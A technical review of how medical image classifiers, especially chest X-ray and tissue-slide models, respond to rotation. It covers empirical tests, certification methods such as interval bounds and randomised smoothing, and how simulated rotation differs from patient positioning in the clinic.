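There is less evidence on models that match images to free text or answer questions about them. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) tested BiomedCLIP, which scores how well a description fits a medical image, on a picture of a liver abscess. The score was 0.4587 with the picture upright and 0.3061 with it upside down. When the picture was upside down, the model no longer connected the words "the right lobe" with the corresponding part of the picture, and printed numbers contributed most to the score. The researchers think this happened because nearly all medical images in the training data have a standard orientation.

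This is a single image at an extreme angle. A lower score also does not necessarily mean a wrong answer, because such a model picks the description with the highest score, and the scores of the wrong descriptions may fall too.

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tested general image-and-text models on non-medical pictures whose meaning can change when they are upside down. In one task, the models had to choose the correct upside-down version of a picture from four candidates, and they scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing. This task requires a model to work out what rotation does to a picture, which a cancer classifier never has to do, so a model could fail it and still recognise a tumour in a tilted X-ray. Neither study measures how often a general model's diagnosis changes at 5, 10 or 15 degrees.

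### Changed answers behind a steady average

One task was to separate harmless bowel polyps from precancerous ones in 977 images. When the researchers averaged over the eight versions, the tissue models changed their answer on an average of about 34 images. Roughly half of the changes corrected an error and half introduced one, so balanced accuracy rose by only 0.11 percentage points. Reporting accuracy alone would suggest that orientation made no difference, even though around 17 images went from a right answer to a wrong one.

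Whether this matters depends on the requirement. Under the per-angle criterion, corrections can make up for new errors. Under the all-angles criterion they cannot.

AUC can also hide a shift in a model's scores. Islam and colleagues found that changing the brightness or contrast of X-rays usually left AUC stable, even though sensitivity and the false alarm rate shifted at a fixed threshold. If an alteration lowers every patient's score by the same amount, the ranking of patients and the AUC stay the same, but some patients with cancer fall below the threshold. Rotation could have the same effect, so a rotation test should use the threshold that the hospital will use.

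### What training on rotated images achieves

Training on rotated images generally helps, although the size of the benefit varies between studies. In the kidney slides, Elphick and colleagues found that models trained on rotated images had significantly more stable representations than the rest. The twelve models also differ in size, design and training data, so training on rotated images may not explain the whole gap.

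Chen and colleagues made a closer comparison by using the same six general models in two ways. They either left the network unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its output, or retrained the whole network on tissue images with random quarter turns and mirroring. Averaging over the eight versions improved balanced accuracy by 1.28 percentage points with the unchanged networks and 0.80 with the retrained ones, which suggests that the retrained models depended less on orientation. Retraining also raised balanced accuracy on single images from 71.5% to 79.9%.

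The effect of retraining seems to have depended on the amount of training data. Retraining cut the benefit of averaging by a factor of 2.5 on the 31-class set, which has about 190,000 training images, but made no difference on the polyp set, which has 2,175. Retraining also adapted the network to tissue and included changes in colour, blur and cropping, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rotation.

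Such training may not be enough. Young and colleagues trained their skin classifiers with rotation and the other changes, and were surprised that the classifiers remained so sensitive to them. They suggest that training can cover only some of the infinitely many ways to alter an image. Scores close to the threshold are another possible explanation, because even slight sensitivity to rotation will change some of those answers. Averaging predictions over altered copies did not improve the AUC in their study, whereas on tissue tiles it usually raised accuracy slightly.

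Training also affects what a test can show, as it did for the traffic-sign classifiers that Berghoff and colleagues tested. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) likewise argues that tests with simple changes such as rotation can overestimate robustness, because developers use similar changes in training.

Developers can also build rotation tolerance into a network's design. *SRE-Conv* (2025) does this with filters that stay the same when rotated. On rotated images from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, its network performed better than ordinary networks, especially on images of tissue, skin, retina and blood cells, which have no fixed orientation. On upright images, its performance did not differ significantly overall from that of a standard network about three times its size.

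The network that ignores orientation did badly on a set of organ images that all face the same way, because it could not use orientation to help identify the organ. Chest X-rays also have a usual orientation. If the requirement is to tolerate rotations of up to 15 degrees, a network that treats every angle alike may therefore lose useful information to gain tolerance beyond what is required.

### Whether more accurate models tolerate more rotation

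On tissue slides, more accurate models tended to tolerate rotation better. On the 31-class set, the more accurate a model was on single images, the less it gained from averaging over the eight versions, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The correlation was −0.75 on the bowel images with standardised colours and weak on the other two sets. A more accurate model has fewer errors for averaging to correct, which would produce some of this pattern even if rotation affected all the models equally. But the larger tissue models also changed their answers less often, which fits the finding that their tiles lie farther from the boundary between answers.

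The pattern is less clear for X-rays. Of the four chest models, MedProbCLIP was the best on upright images and the most consistent under rotation. But CXR-CLIP, which came second on upright images, declined faster than MedProbCLIP, and CLIP, which came third, did well at the largest angles. The bone-age model had won a contest on accuracy but was not robust to rotation. An X-ray model can score highly on upright images without ever being given a heavily tilted one, whereas a tissue model can hardly become accurate without learning to handle rotation, because tissue appears in images at every angle.

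Perfect tolerance does not guarantee accuracy either. Chen and colleagues included a small network designed to give all eight versions of a tile the same answer, so any error applies to all eight.

### Why the results do not fit on one scale

The studies differ in what they rotated, how far, and what they counted as correct.

| Study | Rotation | Basis for the range | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
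| Santomartino and colleagues | Angles not stated, tested alongside other changes | Lack of a standard orientation in practice | Bone age on record |
| Horst and colleagues | Random | Same settings as in training | Bone age on record |
| Young and colleagues | Pooled with mirroring, brightness and contrast | Changes common in training | Final diagnosis of the lesion |
| Elallaf and colleagues | Several levels of severity | Described as clinically relevant, without measured tilts | Report written for that X-ray |
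| Elphick and colleagues | Full circle in 15-degree steps | Even division of the circle | None, since the test compares representations |
| Chen and colleagues | Quarter turns and mirror images | Symmetries of a square | Label of the original tile |

None of these ranges comes from a stated safety requirement. The choice of range is best justified for tissue slides, because a tile can arrive at any angle. For chest X-rays, Elallaf and colleagues call moderate rotations typical of clinical variation but cite no measurements of tilt.

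It is reasonable for rotated images to keep their original labels in all these tests, although rotation can make the evidence harder to see. For Young and colleagues, fourteen dermatologists judged the original photographs of the veterans' skin, not the rotated versions. The chest X-ray and tissue studies report no clinical review of their rotated images, though quarter turns hardly need one because they keep every pixel.

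An error in months, a relative matching score and an overlap between similar tiles cannot be converted into one another, and none of them is a sensitivity, the share of patients with a disease whom a classifier detects. The chest X-ray study and the kidney slide study also don't report the interpolation rule or the filler, both of which changed results substantially in tests on small photographs. The 15-degree requirement calls for the sensitivity at each small angle, which none of the six studies reports.

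## What can be claimed about the angles between those tested

A sweep in 1-degree steps can determine whether the classifier meets the complete requirement for chest X-rays, because that requirement lists only whole-degree angles. The original wording, "up to 15 degrees", covers every angle in the range, including fractional ones such as 7.5 degrees. A 1-degree turn moves the corners of a 224 by 224 image by 2.8 pixels, so rotations between 7 and 8 degrees produce many different images that the sweep does not test.

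A finer sweep only narrows the gaps between tested angles. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, point out that a tester could try a million evenly spaced angles between 0 and 90 degrees and still miss a failure between 30 and 30.00009 degrees. To rule out such failures, the team needs a certificate, meaning a proof, or a bound with stated confidence, that the classifier gives the same answer for one image at every angle in an interval.

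### When a step is small enough

Most classifiers score each category and output the one with the highest score. Let the lead, m, be the score of the correct category minus the highest score of any other. The answer is correct when the lead is positive. If a classifier gives only a cancer score, its lead on an X-ray with cancer is that score minus the decision threshold.

Suppose the lead cannot change by more than L for each degree of rotation. (Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.) If the lead at a tested angle θ₀ is m, the lead at any other angle θ is at least:

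m − L × |θ − θ₀|

This is positive whenever θ is less than m ÷ L degrees from θ₀. With m = 2 and L = 5, the answer cannot change within 0.4 degrees of the tested angle.

Each gap in a sweep has a tested angle at both ends. If the leads there are m₁ and m₂, the protected stretches are m₁ ÷ L and m₂ ÷ L degrees long, and together they cover the gap when:

step < (m₁ + m₂) ÷ L

With a lead of 2 at both ends and L = 5, the step must be under 0.8 degrees. A 1-degree step is too coarse because the lead at 7.5 degrees could be as low as 2 − 5 × 0.5 = −0.5, which would be a wrong answer. With a half-degree step, the lead halfway between two tested angles is at least 2 − 5 × 0.25 = 0.75.

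The largest safe step differs between X-rays. Leads of 4 and 3 allow a step of up to 1.4 degrees, while leads of 0.1 at both ends require a step under 0.04 degrees. When the team refines the sweep around failures, it could halve each gap until the rule holds for every piece, instead of stopping at an eighth of a degree.

### Why a usable L is hard to obtain

The sweep can give only a lower limit on L. If the lead falls from 4 at 7 degrees to 1 at 8 degrees, L must be at least 3, but it could be higher because the lead may fall faster and recover between those angles. A step size based on the largest change in the sweep may therefore be too large.

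A proof needs an upper limit on how much the network can magnify a difference in its input. One way to get this is to calculate the limit for each layer and multiply the results. If each layer can at most double a difference, ten layers can magnify it up to 1,024 times, and fifty layers up to about 10¹⁵ times. A real network magnifies differences far less than this, because its layers rarely all magnify the same difference as much as they can. But a proof that used an L of around 10¹⁵ would need the step between tested angles to be far below a billionth of a degree.

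Rotating the image with nearest-neighbour interpolation also makes L infinite, because pixels jump from one value to another at certain angles. Bilinear interpolation makes the values change smoothly inside the picture, but a pixel can still jump when filler replaces the picture's content at the border. Blackening everything outside a central circle in every copy prevents those border jumps.

Some tools still work with the network's own rate of change. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), a study of changes in camera viewpoint, names DeepGO and GeoRobust as examples. It applies the same mathematics to the pixels instead, where the formulas are simpler.

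Without a proven L, the team can still estimate how often the classifier misses a cancer between the tested angles. In the model results statement, the classifier found the cancer at all 31 angles in 352 patients. The team could test each of these patients at one more angle, drawn at random from the whole range. If the classifier were right every time, the team could say with 95% confidence that the chance of a miss for such a patient at a random angle is below about 0.85%. The classifier could still fail at some angles for some patients, provided those angles were rare.

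### Checking every distinct image

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, found a case in which testing alone can cover a whole range. Their tool, VeriVis, relies on rounding. There are infinitely many angles between −2 and 2 degrees, but if the software rounds each pixel's new position to the nearest grid point, many of them produce exactly the same image.

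In an image of 3 by 3 pixels centred at (0, 0), an anticlockwise rotation by θ takes the pixel at (1, 0) to (cos θ, sin θ). Below 30 degrees, this position rounds to (1, 0). At 30 degrees its height reaches 0.5, and it rounds to (1, 1). At 60 degrees its horizontal distance falls to 0.5, and it rounds to (0, 1). The rounded position doesn't change between 30 and 60 degrees, so for this pixel one test there covers all of those angles. Other pixels move at other angles, and the corner pixels first move at 24.3 degrees.

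VeriVis calculates every angle at which any pixel moves, sorts these angles, and runs the classifier on each distinct image. If the classifier gives the same answer for all of these images, it gives that answer at every angle in the range. The method does not need access to the network's internals, so it works for any image classifier.

For rotations of up to 2 degrees each way, Pei and colleagues report at most 95,496 angles for a 224 by 224 image and 225,552 for a 299 by 299 image in their results. Their introduction gives 95,496 for the larger image, which appears to be a slip. A rough count supports the figures in the results. Over a total turn of 4 degrees (0.07 radians), a pixel that is x columns and y rows from the centre moves about 0.07y pixels sideways and 0.07x pixels up or down, and it crosses one rounding boundary for each pixel it moves. In a 224 by 224 image, x and y both average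 56, so each of the 50,176 pixels makes about 7.8 crossings, for a total of about 392,000. Pixels a quarter turn apart cross at the same angles, so there are about 98,000 distinct angles. The same count for the larger image gives about 233,000.

The table shows how many of these angles changed a classifier's answer, on average over ten everyday photographs.

| Classifier | Image size | Angles that changed the answer | Share of the maximum |
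|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 224 by 224 | 8,783 | 9% |
| ResNet-50 | 224 by 224 | 9,758 | 10% |
| MobileNet | 224 by 224 | 11,459 | 12% |
| VGG-19 | 224 by 224 | 25,308 | 27% |
| Xception | 299 by 299 | 10,604 | 5% |
| Inception-v3 | 299 by 299 | 45,643 | 20% |

These shares are high for rotations of at most 2 degrees. But with only ten photographs, two or three that were borderline for the classifier could account for most of the changes. The test also compares each answer with the classifier's answer on the original image, so some changes may be corrections.

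In a separate test on a steering network for cars, widening the range by half, from 2 to 3 degrees each way, more than doubled the number of failures per image, from 1,361 to 3,573.

VGG-19 took about 12 minutes per photograph on a laptop. A range of 15 degrees each way is 7.5 times as wide, so a 224 by 224 X-ray would need about 700,000 runs. At the laptop's speed, that would take an hour and a half per X-ray, or 25 days for all 400. A team with faster hardware could manage this. But the number of angles grows with the cube of the image's width, and a stored X-ray 3,000 pixels wide would have well over a billion. The method is therefore practical only if the team rotates the image after the product has shrunk it.

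Interpolation is the larger obstacle. The count assumes that every pixel keeps its original value and only changes place, as in nearest-neighbour interpolation. With bilinear interpolation, pixel values also change with the angle, and *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) considers it infeasible to enumerate the results. A certificate from VeriVis would not apply to the bilinear copies in the running example.

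### Bounding every pixel over an interval

Another kind of certificate uses intervals of angles instead of single angles. For every pixel, software calculates the lowest and highest values the pixel can have at any angle between, say, 7 and 8 degrees. It passes these limits through the network one layer at a time to get limits on each category's score. If the lower limit for the right category is above the upper limit for every other category, the classifier is right at every angle in the interval.

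If the limits overlap, the result is undecided, because the classifier may fail somewhere in the interval or the limits may be too loose. Simple limits are often loose because they ignore that all the pixels depend on the same angle. Suppose a classifier takes two pixels, a and b, and its lead is 3a − 2b − 0.2. As the angle goes from 7 to 8 degrees, both pixels brighten together from 0.4 to 0.6. The true lead rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so the classifier's answer never changes. But limits that let each pixel vary separately between 0.4 and 0.6 also allow a = 0.4 with b = 0.6. That gives a lead of −0.2, so the certificate fails.

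Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, reduce this problem by making the limits depend on the angle. Their tool, DeepG, encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines. They illustrate the method with one pixel of a handwritten digit that turns through 45 degrees. For the lower line, DeepG does the following:

1. It calculates the pixel's value at a few random angles.
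2. It fits the closest line that stays at or below all of these values. In the example, the line starts at 1.07 and falls by 0.9 per radian, or about 0.016 per degree.
3. It works out how far the true curve could dip below the line between the sampled angles. In the example, this is at most 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
4. It lowers the line by the sum of the two, 0.10, so that the line lies below the curve at every angle.

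| Angle | 5.7° | 11.5° | 22.9° | 28.6° | 40.1° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Fitted line | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Lowered line | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The third step uses the same reasoning as the rule for step size. If the gap between the curve and the line changes by at most L per degree, then over an interval of width w it cannot fall more than L × w ÷ 2 below its value at the midpoint. Here L is easy to calculate from how fast the pixel moves and how sharply the brightness varies around it. A pixel 80 pixels from the centre moves 1.4 pixels per degree. If the brightness nearby varies by at most 10 grey levels per pixel in any direction, the pixel's value changes by at most 14 levels per degree.

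Balunović and colleagues took 100 random test images from each collection and excluded those that the network misclassified before rotation. On handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels), DeepG certified 87.8% of the remaining images for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, compared with 7.1% for plain intervals. On the photographs of CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels), it certified 87.8% for up to 10 degrees in either direction, compared with 28.4% for plain intervals.

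They also attacked the same images to look for failures, which gives an upper limit on the true figure. The attack succeeded on 10.8% of the photographs, so the network was right at every angle for between 87.8% and 89.2% of them. A team testing rotation tolerance could report its results in the same way. In the running example, the classifier was right at all 31 angles on 352 X-rays, so it can be right at every angle in the range on at most 352. If a tool certified 300 of them, the true number would lie between 300 and 352.

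The range between the two limits is sometimes wider. Mohapatra and colleagues measured the largest angle up to which they could certify an image and the smallest angle at which a fine sweep found a failure. These averaged 43.3 and 48.0 degrees for one digit network, but 10.7 and 30.8 degrees for one CIFAR-10 network. For a typical photograph, nobody knew whether the CIFAR-10 network would fail somewhere within a range of about 20 degrees.

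Results like these depend on splitting the range into small pieces. When Mohapatra and colleagues treated the whole range at once, they could certify the same two networks only up to 0.17 and 0.008 degrees, partly because the pixel limits also admit blends of the rotated images. A blend of one digit at several angles can look like a different digit, and no method can prove that the classifier gives it the original label. The team estimated that a straightforward split would need around 40,000 pieces, and made the task manageable by sharing calculations between neighbouring pieces.

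Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, tighten the limits instead. They replace each straight line with two connected segments, which follow the curve of a pixel's value more closely. On DeepG's digit test they certified 92.9% of images, in 28 seconds each. Most of the gain over DeepG's 87.8% came from a more exact method of passing the limits through the network, since straight lines reached 90.8% with that method. The comparison may also be uneven, because Batten and colleagues describe the test as ten pieces of 3 degrees, or 30 degrees in total, whereas the range in DeepG's test is 60 degrees wide.

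They also tried to certify whole ranges without splitting them, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. On a network with six layers of 256 units, they certified one of 50 digits for rotations of up to 15 degrees, found failures on 16 and left 33 undecided. Results were better for a convolutional network at 10 degrees, where the two-segment limits certified 24 of 50 digits, compared with 10 for straight lines, and took an average of 17 minutes per digit.

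Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) have since rebuilt DeepG's calculations to run on graphics processors. In *Certified geometric robustness*, they report that their version is up to 526 times faster with equivalent precision. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and want to verify software that detects runways during landing. They report substantial results on TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs 64 pixels wide, with networks not trained specially for rotation. A 224 by 224 X-ray has 12 times as many pixels as those photographs and 64 times as many as a digit image.

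### Voting over random rotations

Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with a vote, which avoids analysing the network. For each X-ray, the software makes many copies and rotates each one by a random angle drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It then runs the original classifier on every copy and returns the most common answer.

The vote tolerates tilt because a tilted X-ray produces nearly the same mix of copies. If σ is 30 degrees, the copies of an upright X-ray have angles centred on 0, and the copies of one tilted by 10 degrees have angles centred on 10. The two distributions overlap so much that the vote shares cannot differ greatly. Suppose at least a share p_A of all possible copies would vote for the winning answer, and at most p_B for any other answer. Fischer and colleagues prove that, if rotations combine perfectly, the winner stays the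 same for any tilt up to:

r = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With two possible answers, the formula becomes r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 30 degrees and 90% of copies vote "cancer", the answer holds for rotations up to 30 × 1.28, or about 38 degrees. For a limit of 15 degrees, a share of about 69% is enough. The software estimates these shares from a sample of copies, so the certificate has a confidence level, which was 99% in Fischer and colleagues' experiments.

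Rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 should give the same result as rotating it by 15, but the results differ because interpolation blurs the first image twice and the second only once. Fischer and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this difference, then make the classifier tolerate any change within that limit by taking a second vote over copies with random noise added to the pixels. *TSS* also uses smoothing, and bounds the interpolation error by sampling angles across the range and calculating the most the error can change between them.

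The table sets the results beside those for bounds on pixels.

| Method | Images | Range each way | Certified | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balunović and colleagues | Digits | 30° | 87.8% | Images right when upright |
| Fischer and colleagues | Digits | 30° | 90% | All images |
| Balunović and colleagues | CIFAR-10 photographs | 10° | 87.8% | Images right when upright |
| Fischer and colleagues | CIFAR-10 photographs | 10° | 37% | All images |
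| Fischer and colleagues | ImageNet photographs, 10 categories | 30° | 50% | All images |
| Fischer and colleagues | ImageNet photographs, 1,000 categories | 30° | 16% | All images |
| *TSS* | ImageNet photographs, 1,000 categories | 30° | 30.4% | All images |

On CIFAR-10, DeepG's network correctly classified 71.2% of upright photographs, so its certified share of all photographs was about 63%, well above the 37% for smoothing. Smoothing has the advantage that it scales to ImageNet photographs, which Fischer and colleagues resized to 512 pixels on the shorter side before rotating them.

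For the 1,000-category photographs, however, Fischer and colleagues estimated the interpolation error from ten random angles instead of finding its maximum, so those certificates strictly hold only against angles chosen at random. They also had to correct their published results after finding a bug in their code, so a medical team would need to check certification software as carefully as the classifier.

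The method greatly reduces accuracy. In the paper's experiments, standard ImageNet networks classified 76% of photographs correctly, but networks trained to cope with the added noise classified only 38% correctly, even before the vote. A loss on that scale would rule out a cancer classifier, whatever its tolerance of rotation. The method also requires considerable computation. With 50 random rotations and 2,500 noisy versions of each, one photograph takes 125,000 runs, or about 100 seconds on two graphics cards. The 16% result used 200 rotations and took about 400 seconds, plus the time to estimate the interpolation error.

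Voting can help even without a certificate. Fischer and colleagues attacked ordinary networks by choosing the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees. On CIFAR-10, voting over 1,000 rotated copies, with no added noise, raised accuracy under this attack from 26% to 85%. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 56% to 76%. A manufacturer that adopted such a vote would have to repeat the sweep on the voting version, since patients would depend on that version.

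### Networks with built-in symmetry

Developers can also design a network so that rotation cannot affect its answer, at least at some angles. In a rotation-equivariant network, rotating the input rotates the network's internal maps in the same way, so g(T(x)) = T(g(x)) for a rotation T and a layer g with input x. A final step that ignores position and direction, such as taking the largest value, then gives the same answer for the original and rotated images.

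A common design uses every filter in four orientations, a quarter turn apart. Suppose an edge filter responds to an X-ray with strengths of 5, 1, 0 and 2 in its four orientations. After a quarter turn of the X-ray, the same four numbers appear in a different order, 2, 5, 1 and 0, so the largest is still 5. The numbers match exactly because a quarter turn of a square image only moves pixels to new places on the grid. The rest of the network must also preserve this symmetry, and a layer that shrinks the image by keeping every second pixel, starting from the top left corner, can break it.

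At 7 degrees, interpolation and filler change the image, and the filters have no copies at that angle. Adding more filter orientations brings the responses closer together but does not make them equal. The exact guarantee covers 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and only 0 lies within the 15-degree requirement.

How well the approximation works at the angles in between has to be tested. Balunović and colleagues therefore count special architectures as empirical evidence of robustness, not as proof. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Gandikota and colleagues, the interpolation rule strongly affected the results even when software first turned every photograph to a standard orientation.

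### From certified images to new patients

Every certificate described so far concerns one image. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, stress that robustness around tested inputs does not imply robustness around others. If a team certifies 360 of its 400 X-rays for every angle from −15 to 15 degrees, it knows the classifier's answers for those 360 patients across the whole range. For other patients it has only a sample, as in an ordinary sweep. From that sample, it can infer with 95% confidence that the same tool would certify at least about 87% of similar patients.

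If a hospital certifies each new X-ray as it arrives, some may already be tilted, with no upright version for comparison. A certificate for a tilted image shows that further rotation by software would not change the answer. As Fischer and colleagues explain, it does not prove that the upright image would have received the same answer, because turning the picture back does not restore its original pixels. They deal with this by estimating in advance how large the interpolation error is for nearly all images of a given kind. In a trial on 100 images of digits that they had rotated by up to 30 degrees, they certified for 91 that the answer was correct and matched the answer for the original. Without the diagnosis, though, a hospital could not tell whether a certified answer was correct.

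Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen propose a guarantee that covers new inputs. They look for the smallest lead, δ, such that no image with a lead of at least δ can change category under a given alteration. If a hospital knew δ for rotations of up to 15 degrees, it could send any new X-ray with a lead below δ to a radiologist. Their tool calculates upper and lower bounds on δ, and they tested it with a three-hour time limit on networks that classify digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. The tool has to consider every possible image, including meaningless noise, because nobody has a formal definition of a real image. The resulting δ could therefore be much higher than real chest X-rays require, and the hospital might have to send most of its X-rays to a radiologist.

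## How simulated rotation differs from rotation in the clinic

Every test and certificate described so far applies to images rotated by software. In a hospital, "rotation" can mean three different events, and rotating a finished image reproduces some of them better than others.

| Event | What happens | Does turning the stored image reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| In-plane tilt | The detector or the patient leans sideways, so the spine slants across the picture | Yes for the anatomy, but not for the borders, markers and corners |
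| Patient rotation | The patient twists about the body's long axis, so one shoulder is closer to the detector | No |
| Storage error | Someone saves the file a quarter turn or a mirror image out of place | Yes, exactly, with a quarter turn or a flip |

A sweep from −15 to 15 degrees covers only in-plane tilt. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (2025) notes that X-ray databases often contain images in various rotations. Such storage errors need either a separate test with the eight quarter-turned and mirrored versions of each image or software that corrects the orientation first.

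Patient rotation is harder to deal with. A team that sets its limit by measuring the slant of the spine may miss it, because a twisted patient's spine can still run straight up the image.

### Why a flat image cannot show a turned patient

An X-ray picture is a kind of shadow. Rays leave a small source and pass through the chest, and each pixel records how much the tissue along one ray weakened the beam. Measure positions from the body's long axis, with x across the chest, y up it and z from back to front. If the rays are treated as parallel, a structure moves sideways to a new position x′:

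- In-plane tilt by θ: x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ
- Patient rotation by φ: x′ = x cos φ + z sin φ

A flat image shows the x and y positions needed to simulate in-plane tilt, but not the depth z needed to simulate patient rotation, which shifts structures at different depths by different amounts.

Suppose a nodule 1 centimetre wide lies 4 centimetres to the left of the midline and 6 centimetres behind the axis of rotation. The left edge of the heart is 5 centimetres from the midline and 4 centimetres in front of the axis, so the heart's shadow covers the nodule. If the patient turns 10 degrees one way, the centre of the nodule appears about 0.8 centimetres outside the heart's edge, and if the patient turns 10 degrees the other way, 2.7 centimetres inside it. Turning the picture by 10 degrees instead leaves the nodule's centre 1 centimetre inside the edge, as before.

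Real X-rays also spread out from the source, so structures farther from the detector look larger, and a twist changes those distances. Rotating the image is geometrically exact for a tilt about the centre of the beam, because that tilt leaves the distances unchanged.

Software cannot reliably recover depth from a single X-ray, because each pixel holds only a total for everything along its ray, but it can guess. *RadRotator* (2024) describes a generative model that rotates a single pelvis X-ray by up to 15 degrees about any of three axes. The model learned from more than 2.5 million simulated X-rays made from 5,052 CT scans. A test of a cancer classifier needs the patient's real anatomy, which the model's output may not match even if it looks convincing. If such a model smoothed away a tumour, the label "cancer" would be wrong for the rotated image.

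### How radiographers recognise a turned patient

Radiology Masterclass' *Chest X-ray Quality* explains that the usual check is whether the spinous processes (the bony points at the back of the spine) lie halfway between the inner ends of the collarbones. The collarbones are at the front of the chest, so a twist moves them one way and the spinous processes the other.

Hardy, Scotland and Herron (2015), in *Assessing Sagittal Rotation on Posteroanterior Chest Radiographs*, tested this rule by X-raying a purpose-built rig that imitated chests of different depths at 0, 2, 5, 7, 10 and 15 degrees. The end of the collarbone overlapped the spinous process at 5 degrees in a chest 15 centimetres deep, and at 10 degrees in one 9 centimetres deep. Geometry explains most of the difference, since the sideways shifts are similar: 15 × sin 5° is 1.3 centimetres and 9 × sin 10° is 1.6. A team that grades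 patient rotation by the collarbones alone will therefore overestimate it in people with deep chests.

Wu, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating rotation angle from asymmetric projection of chest*, compared the widths of the two sides of the ribcage instead. They checked their formulas on X-rays of an artificial torso (a trunk phantom) rotated to known angles. With their equipment, each degree of rotation changed the difference in width by 13 to 14 pixels.

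Patient rotation can make an X-ray look like it shows disease. Radiology Masterclass' *Rotated chest X-ray* shows a patient whose heart took up more than half the width of the chest on a rotated X-ray, a common sign of enlargement, but only 47% on a repeat X-ray without rotation. Radiopaedia's *assessment of chest x ray technical adequacy approach* warns that rotation of the patient to the right may produce a false mass in the centre of the chest. A cancer classifier could raise a false alarm on such an image, and testing it on digitally rotated images would not reveal this error.

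Rotating the patient can also reveal disease. In *Oblique views of chest radiography from a designed rotation angle recommendation*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2019) used CT scans of 140 people to make X-ray-like images at 5-degree steps of rotation. The heart's edge reached the edge of the spine after an average turn of 14 degrees to the left or 39 to the right. In 14 other patients with partly hidden lesions, the ratio of the lesion's brightness to that of its surroundings averaged 1.09 in the ordinary frontal view and 1.13 to 1.16 at the recommended angles. They did not test whether radiologists found more lesions.

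### Making turned patients from CT scans

A CT scan does record depth. It divides the body into small blocks, or voxels, each with a value for how strongly the tissue absorbs X-rays. To simulate a chest X-ray of a patient turned by 7 degrees, software does the following:

1. It turns the whole scan by 7 degrees about the body's long axis.
2. It traces a straight line from a simulated source to each pixel of a simulated detector.
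3. It multiplies the absorption of each voxel on the line by the length of the line inside that voxel, and adds up the results.
4. It converts each total into a brightness.

*Machine-Learning Based Detection of Coronary Artery Calcification Using Synthetic Chest X-Rays* (2025) uses this method with a source 1,085.6 millimetres from the detector, and makes side views by turning the CT scan 90 degrees. The labels come from the CT scan, which can show disease that isn't visible on an X-ray.

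*Synthetic chest radiographs with dense anatomical segmentation masks derived from computed tomography* (2023) lists how the simulated images differ from real X-rays. Patients lie on their backs with their arms raised for CT, which moves the organs slightly and changes the position of the shoulders. The simulation also omits scattered X-rays and variation in exposure.

Newer methods reduce the gap between simulated and real X-rays. *Anatomy-Decomposed Chest Computed Tomography (CT) Projections as Scalable Supervision for Bone Suppression* (2026) adjusts the bones and soft tissue to look more realistic but leaves the lungs unchanged. The adjustment reduced a measure of the difference in relative heart width between simulated and real images from 0.078 to 0.025. But a classifier trained on real X-rays distinguished four findings about equally well with and without the adjustment, so a more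 realistic image is not necessarily a better test. A team that uses CT-derived images should first measure sensitivity on them at 0 degrees, then measure how it changes with rotation.

### What comes with a real tilt

Even for in-plane tilt, a turned picture differs from a tilted exposure. Suppose a detector lies 10 degrees askew behind a patient in bed. The chest slants, but the frame of the picture belongs to the detector. Software turns everything in the picture together, which affects three things:

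- Radiographers narrow the beam with metal shutters, which leave a visible border. In a real tilt, this border may line up with the detector, the patient or neither. In a turned copy of an upright X-ray, it slants with the spine.
- A side marker that the X-ray system adds after the exposure stays upright in a real tilt, but slants in a turned copy.
- A real tilt brings new anatomy into the corners, such as part of an upper arm, where a turned copy has only filler.

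Real tilts also tend to come with other problems. In *Call to Action* (Jin, Gilotra and colleagues, 2022), radiology residents graded 500 X-rays taken with portable machines at one American hospital and found quality problems in 231.

| Problem | Share of the 231 X-rays |
|---|---|
| Any patient rotation | 74% |
| Severe patient rotation | 13% |
| Tipping up or down | 43% |
| Wires or other objects over the chest | 50% |
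| Missing anatomy | 50% |

Managers said that some staff were not strong enough to move very sick or heavy patients. For 168 of the 231 X-rays with quality problems, the hospital had another X-ray taken within a week, and in 73 of these cases the comparison showed that the problem had affected the detection of disease. In one patient, a rotated and badly positioned X-ray hid a large collection of fluid that was visible on another X-ray from the same day.

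These figures do not show how often in-plane tilt occurs. The grade for mild rotation included X-rays in which one collarbone looked higher than the other. A sideways lean can also cause this, and nobody measured angles.

A classifier may therefore do worse on tilted X-rays because of the wires, the missing lung or the portable machine. Hawkins and colleagues require developers of a cancer screening system to specify which types and configurations of X-ray device may supply its images. If portable machines are on that list, the test data should include X-rays from them, because rotating images from a fixed machine does not show how the classifier handles images from a portable one.

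### CT and MRI scans

A CT scan is a stack of slices across the body. If the patient twists about the long axis, each slice turns in its own plane, so turning the pixels reproduces patient rotation well. Leaning to one side or tipping forwards is harder to simulate because it moves tissue from one slice to another.

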